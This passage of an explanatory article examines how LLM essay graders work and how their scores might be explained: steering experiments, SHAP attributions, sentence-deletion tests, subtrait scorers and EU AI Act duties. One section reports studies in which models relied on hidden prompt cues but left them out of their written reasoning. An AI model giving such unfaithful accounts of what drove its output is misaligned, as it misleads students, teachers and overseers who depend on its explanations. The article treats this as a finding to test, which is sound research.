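| 2. Opinion emails | 24 | 117 words | 0.63 | 22 of 25 |
| 3. Essay | 30 | 214 words | 0.77 | 25 of 25 |

The last column comes from permutation tests with 1,000 shuffles. To correct for choosing the best layer, Huang and colleagues multiplied each p-value by the number of layers, which is stricter than necessary. Without the correction, 24 models passed on Part 1.

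The human score is clearly decodable for the two longer tasks, but the R² values are probably somewhat too high because each comes from the best of 16 to 42 layers. Shuffling also doesn't test whether a probe relies on a simple cue such as length. The information usually fades by the last layer, where R² was typically a third lower than at the best layer and was below zero in 14 of the 75 combinations of model and part.

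### A direction for each criterion

An overall score can't separate grammar from vocabulary, so the second step used pairs of essays that were meant to differ in one criterion. Huang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B make 26 highly rated responses worse on one criterion at a time while keeping their meaning, length and other qualities, which produced 104 degraded versions. For a response that began "Three tours will be given", the version with worse grammar began "Three tour will be give", and the version with worse spelling began "Three tuors will be given".

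Two trained raters compared every degraded version with its original and named the intended criterion every time. This confirms that the intended criterion was recognisable, but other features of the essays may have changed too. For example, the misspelled version above also lost some capital letters.

The direction for a criterion is the average hidden state of the original responses minus the average for their degraded versions, scaled to length one. Each direction is computed from only 5, 9 or 12 pairs, depending on the part, so it is quite noisy. To measure the noise, Huang and colleagues repeatedly split the pairs in half and compared the directions from the two halves. They kept a comparison between two criteria only if the average similarity between halves was at least 0.6 for both directions, and they corrected the results for the remaining noise. The usual correction would raise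 a measured similarity of 0.35 to 0.5 if both directions had a reliability of 0.7.

| Pair of criteria | Corrected similarity |
|---|---|
| Argument relevance and grammar | −0.10 |
| Argument relevance and cohesion | 0.08 |
| Grammar and cohesion | 0.39 |
| Grammar and vocabulary | 0.49 |
| Vocabulary and cohesion | 0.61 |
| Vocabulary and spelling/punctuation | 0.98 |
| Grammar and spelling/punctuation | 1.00 |

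In Parts 2 and 3, a criterion's direction was usually more similar to the direction for the same criterion in another part than to the directions for other criteria in the same part. In Part 1 the reverse was true. The two highest similarities in the table both come from Part 1, where each direction is based on five pairs. Errors in grammar and spelling are also hard to separate in the texts, so Huang and colleagues don't treat these two results as evidence about the models alone.

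### Steering the score

The third step tested whether these directions affect the score. Huang and colleagues steered the models by changing the hidden state at every token in one layer:

new **h** = **h** + αm**v**

Here **v** is the direction, m is the average length of the hidden states at that layer, and α is a strength between 0.05 and 0.5. They measured the effect with an expected score. At the position where the model would write its score, they took the logits of the digits from 0 to the top of the scale, turned them into probabilities that add up to one, and calculated

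expected score = Σ k × p(k)

If a model gives the digits 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the expected score is 0.4 + 1.5 + 1.2 = 3.1. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the expected score rises to 3.3. The most likely digit is still 3, so the expected score can show changes too small to alter the written score. But it leaves out every token that isn't a digit, and a base model might well give some of those a high probability.

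For five of the six criteria, steering the model along the direction for the criterion on which an essay had been degraded raised the essay's expected score, by an average of 0.17 to 0.36 points depending on the criterion. Steering along the argument relevance direction had no detectable effect (−0.08 points, interval −0.20 to 0.02). That direction was among the most distinct, so this is another case where a model encodes something separately but there is no evidence that the score depends on it.

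Huang and colleagues then compared matching and mismatched directions. They reasoned that if an essay has bad grammar, a model with separate controls for each criterion should respond more to the grammar direction than to the vocabulary direction. Across 74,304 paired comparisons, the matching direction was better by 0.0074 points, or 1.74% of the average size of its effect. They had set 0.05 points or 10% of the effect as the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

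Four criteria affected the score and had reliable directions: grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, and spelling/punctuation. Among these, the matching direction had no detectable advantage in any of the ten possible comparisons, but the intervals for single pairs were wide. A more sensitive test, which cancelled out differences in the directions' general strength, found a small advantage for the matching direction in 9 of 18 pairs, typically 6% of the effect.

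Steering along the direction that best predicted the human score raised the model's score by 0.13 points, less than steering along the rubric directions did. Spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' scores may depend more on surface features than on the information about quality the probe found.

### Noise and overlap

Directions that were too noisy or too similar could hide a real difference between the criteria, so Huang and colleagues made three checks. First, they looked at the quarter of cases with the most reliable directions. Second, they removed the component that all the criteria in a part share. Third, they took two criteria at a time and removed from each direction its overlap with the other.

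| Check | Matching direction | Mismatched direction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliable directions | 0.670 | 0.605 | 0.065 |
| Shared component removed | −0.093 | −0.100 | 0.006 |
| Overlap within each pair removed | 0.194 | 0.181 | 0.013 |

(The effects in the last row are relative to a random direction, which by itself lowered the score by about 0.10.)

Huang and colleagues call the first difference modest, but it is 0.065 points, which exceeds their own threshold of 0.05. Noise may therefore have hidden some of the advantage of matching, and more essays per criterion could reveal a larger one. The other two checks support their conclusion better. When they removed the shared component, the directions no longer raised the score. When they removed only the overlap within a pair, both directions still raised it by similar amounts, and the difference between them could be zero.

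They conclude that the models have one shared control "with five working handles of different strength". But a simpler scorer would give similar results. For example, a scorer could rate grammar and vocabulary separately and add the two ratings. One essay gets 1 for grammar and 3 for vocabulary, and another gets 3 and 1. Steering along grammar adds 0.3 to the grammar rating, so both totals rise from 4 to 4.3. Steering along vocabulary raises both totals by the same amount. The matching direction has no advantage, even though this scorer keeps the two criteria separate.

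Removing the shared component wouldn't expose such a scorer either. If the grammar direction is (1, 0) and the vocabulary direction is (0, 1), their average points along (1, 1). Removing the (1, 1) component from the grammar direction leaves (0.5, −0.5), which raises one rating and lowers the other by the same amount, so the total stays at 4.

If ratings were capped at 3, steering along the vocabulary direction couldn't help an essay that already had a 3 for vocabulary, so the matching direction would help more. The study is therefore good evidence that the scorer doesn't respond mainly to an essay's weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that it has merged the criteria. A more direct test would be to ask the model for separate grammar and vocabulary scores and check whether steering along the grammar direction changes the grammar score more than the vocabulary score.

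### Merged criteria or a halo effect?

Huang and colleagues suggest that the shared control may arise because the models merge criteria that the test keeps apart, or because they reproduce a pattern in human ratings. Human raters are prone to the halo effect, in which a general impression influences the scores for separate criteria. For example, a rater who admires an essay's argument may overlook its grammatical errors. Scores can also correlate without a halo effect, because people who write grammatically often have large vocabularies.

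The BESTEP responses have only overall scores, so they can't settle the matter. Human ratings for each criterion would show how closely the raters' judgements correlate across criteria. Even if the models matched this pattern closely, the match would need explaining, because base models have had no specific training on this test's ratings and would have had to learn the raters' habits from ordinary text.

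Human criterion scores can be very close to overall scores. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) used 140 essays and the ratings of the 12 most consistent of 80 raters. After they adjusted for how strict each rater was, the overall score had rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with the scores for complexity, logic and willingness to communicate. GPT-4.1, an instruction-tuned model, predicted the human complexity score better when asked for an overall score (0.93) than when asked about complexity (0.85). For willingness to communicate, the figures were 0.91 and 0.34.

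A model can therefore appear to score a criterion well by judging only overall quality. But the drop to 0.34 means GPT-4.1 did something different when asked about willingness to communicate, even if the result had little to do with the raters' judgements.

Bannò and colleagues then tested whether models could identify the criteria on which a student was unusually weak or strong relative to their own average. They used a measure that gives extra weight to avoiding false alarms. For weaknesses, GPT-4.1 scored 33.7 and a single human rater scored 31.4, while flagging everything would score about 12. For strengths, GPT-4.1 scored 32.0 and the human rater 34.6. The model seems to distinguish criteria about as well as one rater does, though neither does it very well. Two raters together beat all three models in the study.

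*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the halo effect in instruction-tuned models from four companies as the correlation that remained between criterion scores after accounting for the essay's quality and the rater's strictness. On one set of English essays, the median correlation was 0.19 for the models, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On a second set, it was 0.37 for the models, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters. In an earlier comparison in the same study, which used different essays for humans and models, the models showed the stronger halo effect, so Sunkavalli regards the question as open.

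Asking for each criterion's score in a separate request roughly halved the models' halo effect, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16, without any change to the models. Some of the effect must therefore come from producing all the scores in one reply.

### Do instruction-tuned scorers do better?

The scorers that schools and testing companies use have usually had more training than the base models Huang and colleagues studied. The base models' scores had a median correlation of only 0.41 with human scores. In the seven models with correlations of at least 0.6, the matching direction was still only 0.011 points better, but this is a small group chosen after the results were known. The study also used a single grading prompt and steered one layer at a time, and other layers may compensate for the change. Steering tests on instruction-tuned versions of the same models are the obvious next step. For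 now, the evidence on scorers with more training comes from changing the essay or the prompt.

In *Beyond Agreement*, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) edited essays to change one aspect covered by the rubric at a time. On essays from the TOEFL English test, a fine-tuned DeBERTa (a relative of BERT) agreed with human raters far better (QWK 0.74) than GPT-4 did without any examples (0.38). Adding spelling mistakes greatly lowered both models' scores. Putting all of an essay's sentences in random order lowered DeBERTa's score by only 0.06 points on a five-point scale, and GPT-4's by 0.29. DeBERTa's scores thus barely depended on organisation, despite its better agreement with human raters, and even GPT-4's penalty seems light for a scrambled essay.

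A rubric also limits what should count towards a score, and models don't always follow those limits. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 20 short essays and rewrote each in three ways. They told Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to grade only content and not to penalise grammar, style or informal language. On a ten-point scale, informal wording lowered an essay's score by 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen, and phrasing typical of non-native speakers lowered it by 1.35 and 0.90. Scores for answers in mathematics and programming barely fell.

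The penalties are large for something the prompt explicitly excluded, although the sample is only twenty essays and an informal rewrite may slightly weaken an argument even when the writer tries to preserve it. Jadhav and colleagues suspect that the models' weights link informal language with poor quality too strongly for an instruction to override, but they examined only the scores. Researchers could test this by using the paired essays to find a direction for informality in the hidden states, then removing it. If the suspicion is right, the penalty should shrink, while weak arguments should still lose marks.

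Researchers have made similar complaints about newer systems, including on real coursework. A team led by the University of Cambridge (2026) tested three leading systems, including the versions of Claude and ChatGPT current in April 2026, on more than 750 psychology essays from three British universities. The systems gave the same broad grade as the human examiners 35% to 65% of the time, and the researchers found them "oversensitive to linguistic features". In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), a model was also stricter about formal correctness than human raters, who were more lenient when the message was clear.

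Models can also differ in how high they score the same essays. Sunkavalli had 12 models score 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest averaged 189 points below. Rewording the rubric barely changed the ranking of models by strictness in Portuguese, but changed it considerably in English.

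Sometimes a model does better with less of the rubric. *Learning to Grade Efficiently* (2026) scored essays for the IELTS English test with and without the detailed official descriptions of the criteria. In the best set-up, removing the descriptions raised the QWK from 0.485 to 0.566. The model evidently applied its own standard, which in this case matched the examiners' judgements better than its interpretation of their written rubric did.

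## What would count as an explanation of a grade?

Suppose Maya's ninety-word essay, which cites the assigned reading, gets a 3 out of 6 from an automated grader. She wants to know what she would have to change to get a 4, and whether she lost marks for something outside the rubric, in which case she could appeal. Automated feedback may help with only part of this. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), a study of an undergraduate software engineering course, found that a language model's feedback could show teachers what students had left out but not what they had misunderstood. The feedback was also positive in tone regardless of the answer's quality.

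Maya's teacher has to decide whether to accept the 3 and whether other essays in the class have the same problem. The test provider needs to know what affects scores across thousands of essays, including causes unrelated to the students. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) added a short "strict grader" preamble to the grading instructions for two computer-science exams. In 14 of 17 open models, the average error rose to 8 points or more, and three models stopped grading. Two sentences about withholding credit, including "never give partial credit", caused the damage. If something like this had caused Maya's 3, she could not have found it by rereading her essay.

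### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it describes what produced the score. Suppose the grader adds a comment that Maya doesn't develop her evidence. Her teacher would probably agree, since ninety words leave little room for development. But if the score was based on length, the comment is plausible but unfaithful, and Maya could replace her weakest sentences with better evidence of the same length and get another 3.

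A rationale is a comment that a model writes to justify its score. Rationales are easy to produce, and studies often test only whether they are plausible. In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025), GPT-4o compared 1,000 essay-scoring rationales from a small model with those of the larger model that had taught it. GPT-4o judged the small model's rationale at least as accurate 66.7% of the time, and both rationales poor 9.2% of the time. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, measured how similar models' rationales were to those of human raters. Neither comparison can establish faithfulness, because a model could score an essay by its length and then write exactly what a good rater would write.

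Evidence from other tasks suggests that models do leave out what influenced them. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models relied on hidden cues in the prompt but omitted them from their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that newer reasoning models also seldom mentioned hints that had clearly affected their answers. A rationale for Maya's 3 is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about the grader that still needs testing.

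### Dividing a score among features

SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, doesn't rely on the model's own account. It divides the difference between one score and an average score among the features of the input. Suppose there are only two features, length and evidence, and the researcher can replace either with its average value:

| Length | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 3.6 |
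| Maya's | Average | 2.8 |
| Average | Maya's | 4.2 |
| Maya's | Maya's | 3.0 |

Switching to Maya's length lowers the score by 0.8 if done first and by 1.2 if done after switching to her evidence. SHAP averages over both orders, so length contributes −1.0. Switching to her evidence raises the score by 0.6 if done first and by 0.2 if done second, so evidence contributes +0.4. The contributions add up to the full difference, since 3.6 − 1.0 + 0.4 = 3.0. But they don't directly predict what a change to the essay would do. If Maya's evidence were average, her score would fall by 0.2, not 0.4, because good evidence helps such a short essay less.

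In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) used SHAP to explain six DeBERTa models that scored school writing. There were two models for each of three writing prompts, one scoring Expression and the other Conventions, which covers grammar, mechanics and usage. Each prompt had about 12,700 responses. Hemenway and Wolfe described each response with 61 measurable features, such as average clause length. For each DeBERTa model, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to imitate the model's scores from these features. The forests reproduced 81% to 95% of the variance in DeBERTa's scores on new responses. Hemenway and Wolfe then used SHAP to divide the forests' predictions among the features.

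The most important feature in all six cases was "cohesion strength", which combines word overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. Features that matched the rubric accounted for 90% to 95% of the importance of the top 15 features for Expression, but only 12% to 18% for Conventions. This could mean that the Conventions models reward long, connected answers more than correct grammar. However, the grammar features were crude (one checked only for certain subject–verb agreement errors), and a single researcher decided which features matched the rubric. Hemenway and Wolfe say they can't tell these explanations apart.

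SHAP can produce values for Maya's essay alone, but here they would describe the forest, not DeBERTa. If DeBERTa's scores had a standard deviation of one point, the forest's predictions would typically differ from them by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Even a forest that matched DeBERTa's scores perfectly might use different features, because long essays also tend to differ from short ones in vocabulary and cohesion.

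### Deleting the sentences an explanation names

If an explanation names the sentences that produced a score, deleting them should change the score. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, ran this test on models that scored transcripts of mathematics lessons from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. They used SHAP to rank the sentences for eight fine-tuned models from the BERT family. Nine prompted language models instead listed ten sentences as the most influential, so the study tested rationales written as lists, not prose.

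Bueno and colleagues deleted the ten sentences one by one and rescored the transcript each time. For six of the models, they also deleted random sentences of similar length. The table gives the average fall in the score per deletion.

| Model | Who or what chose the sentences | Chosen sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.033 | 0.008 |
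| DeBERTa-v3 large | SHAP | 0.005 | −0.006 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself | 0.017 | −0.008 |
| Mistral Small | The model itself | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model itself | 0.039 | −0.004 |

They conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful than the language models' lists, but the table doesn't support so strong a claim. Across all the models, the average fall was about 0.018 points with SHAP and 0.017 with the lists, and the largest single fall was with a language model's own list. The case for SHAP depends more on its steadier effects and on a further test, in which sentences chosen for one kind of model were deleted from the input of the other. Deleting the sentences chosen by SHAP often shifted the language models' scores at the first deletion, while deleting those chosen by the language models had little effect on the fine-tuned models. But a language model's list is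 supposed to explain that model's own score, so it isn't unfaithful just because it doesn't explain another model's score.

The scorers were also inaccurate. The best had an average error of 0.96 points, no better than giving every transcript the same score. Rises and falls can also cancel out in the measure, so a correct list of five helpful and five harmful sentences could score close to zero.

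The deletion test has another drawback for Maya. Removing a sentence from a ninety-word essay makes it noticeably shorter, so the score might drop because of the length and not because of anything in the sentence. Replacing the sentence with a matched one, as in the causal tracing example, would avoid this.

### Scores for smaller parts of the rubric

Teachers may find a profile of strengths and weaknesses more useful than a list of sentences. Pearson, a large testing company, has built a prototype that divides each trait in a rubric into subtraits. *Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation* (Andrade-Lotero, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4o mini scored 225 middle-school responses on eight subtraits, such as the introduction and the use of facts and quotations. The model also had to extract the passage that supported each score.

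Agreement between two human raters, measured by QWK, ranged from 0.38 to 0.68. Between the model and a human it ranged from 0.28 to 0.49, well below the 0.70 that high-stakes tests usually require. The model did best on facts and quotations, the subtrait closest to Maya's use of evidence, but gave the lowest score to only 8% of the responses that deserved it. It also sometimes highlighted odd passages to support its scores, such as the entire text of a response that had no conclusion, where the human raters highlighted nothing.

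The model's scores changed little over ten runs, so the low agreement isn't mainly due to random variation. A student could get the same wrong diagnosis every time. Even accurate subtrait scores would not explain Maya's 3 if another model had produced it without using them. They would describe her essay, which is useful for teaching, but the grader might have given the 3 for other reasons.

### From an average to one essay

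Probes and interventions both examine the grader directly, but only an intervention can test whether Maya's score depends on what a probe finds. Researchers usually report the results as averages. When Huang and colleagues steered models along the direction for an essay's weakness, the score rose by an average of 0.36 points at the strongest setting. This worked barely better than using another criterion's direction, and they did not report the effect on any single essay. The accuracy of the misconception probes is also an average over hundreds of answers.

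An average rise of 0.36 could mean that every essay gained about that much, or that 36% of essays gained a full point and the rest gained nothing. The effect on a single grade also depends on rounding. If the grader's unrounded score for Maya was 3.4, a rise of 0.36 would give her a 4, but if it was 2.6, she would still have a 3. The SHAP importance figures don't even show the direction of an effect, because Hemenway and Wolfe averaged the sizes of the contributions without their signs. A feature that raises half of all scores by 0.3 and lowers the other half by 0.3 gets the same importance figure as one that raises them all by 0.3.

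A test of Maya's own grade would have to begin with a specific claim, for example that she got a 3 and not a 4 because the essay is too short. A researcher could then proceed as follows:

1. Write several longer versions of the essay without better evidence, and several versions with better evidence but the same length.
2. Score the original and every version repeatedly, to separate the effect of the changes from random variation.
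3. Run the grader on the original again, but change its hidden state along a "length" direction to match the longer versions. Compare the result with an equally large change along an "evidence" direction and along random ones.

If the longer versions get a 4 and those with better evidence still get a 3, length is a good explanation. If both kinds get a 4, either change is enough to raise the grade. If only versions with both changes get a 4, the two causes work together. The test needs several versions of each kind because a single rewrite might also change the tone or the number of paragraphs.

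Maya would learn what to change from the first two steps alone, and they don't require access to the model's hidden states. The third tests whether the model's representation of length accounts for the effect, which matters more to a provider trying to repair the grader. Doing all this for every essay would be too expensive, but a provider could do it for appeals and a random sample of grades.

### Building the scorer from separate parts

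Another option is to design a scorer whose grades are easier to explain. Huang and colleagues describe a 2026 report by Madnani, Mulcaire and Cai on the Duolingo English Test, which divides writing ability into components. A rating from a language model can affect the final score only through the component it belongs to, so the provider can measure how much each component contributed. Madnani, Mulcaire and Cai argue that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability".

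Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers, 2026* (2026) lists four criteria for writing: content, discourse coherence, grammar and lexis (vocabulary). The overall test score is the average of the scores for listening, speaking, reading and writing, rounded to a multiple of 5. Duolingo reports that its automated scores agree with human ones about 85% of the time, about as often as two human raters agree with each other.

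A simple version for Maya might be

score = 0.5 × evidence + 0.3 × organisation + 0.2 × grammar

With 2 for evidence and 4 for each of the others, she gets 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 3.0. Raising evidence to 4 would give her a 4.0. This explanation is faithful by construction, because the formula produced the score. But it doesn't explain why the model gave her a 2 for evidence. If that rating actually depends on length, a penalty for length will appear as a penalty for weak evidence.

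Bruno and Becker (2025), in *Explainable Writing Scores via Fine-grained, LLM-Generated Features*, built a scorer of this kind at Pearson for six eighth-grade story-writing tasks. A language model rated each story on five subtraits, and a linear regression combined the ratings. With GPT-4o mini, the average QWK with human scores was 0.81, considerably lower than the 0.89 to 0.93 for the models Pearson had deployed on the same tasks. Bruno and Becker also had no human ratings of the subtraits to check the model's ratings against.

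The visible weights made one problem easy to find. With GPT-4o mini, narrative techniques such as dialogue and pacing received 34% of the weight and descriptive language 8%. With Gemma 7B, descriptive language received 47% and the conclusion only 1%. A writing teacher could object to the Gemma 7B weights without knowing anything about machine learning. A less obvious drawback of the design is that students can't earn marks for a quality that none of the five subtraits covers.

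### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Providers must manage risks, document how the system works, keep logs, and give schools the information they need to interpret its output. They must also design the system so that a person can oversee and overrule it. Schools must assign that oversight to someone competent and tell students that the system is in use.

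These rules do not apply yet. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported the original date as August 2026 and gave evaluating school exams as an example of a high-risk use. The European Parliament and the Council adopted a delay in June 2026, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in education, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and systems built into products have until 2 August 2028.

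Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A failed university entrance test is more likely to qualify than a 3 on Maya's homework. The right depends on the high-risk classification, so it will probably matter in practice only from December 2027.

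The duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, such as a school or university. The Act doesn't prescribe a test of faithfulness or require the organisation to examine hidden states. A school that receives only a score and a rationale from its provider could pass both on to a student without knowing whether the rationale had anything to do with the score.
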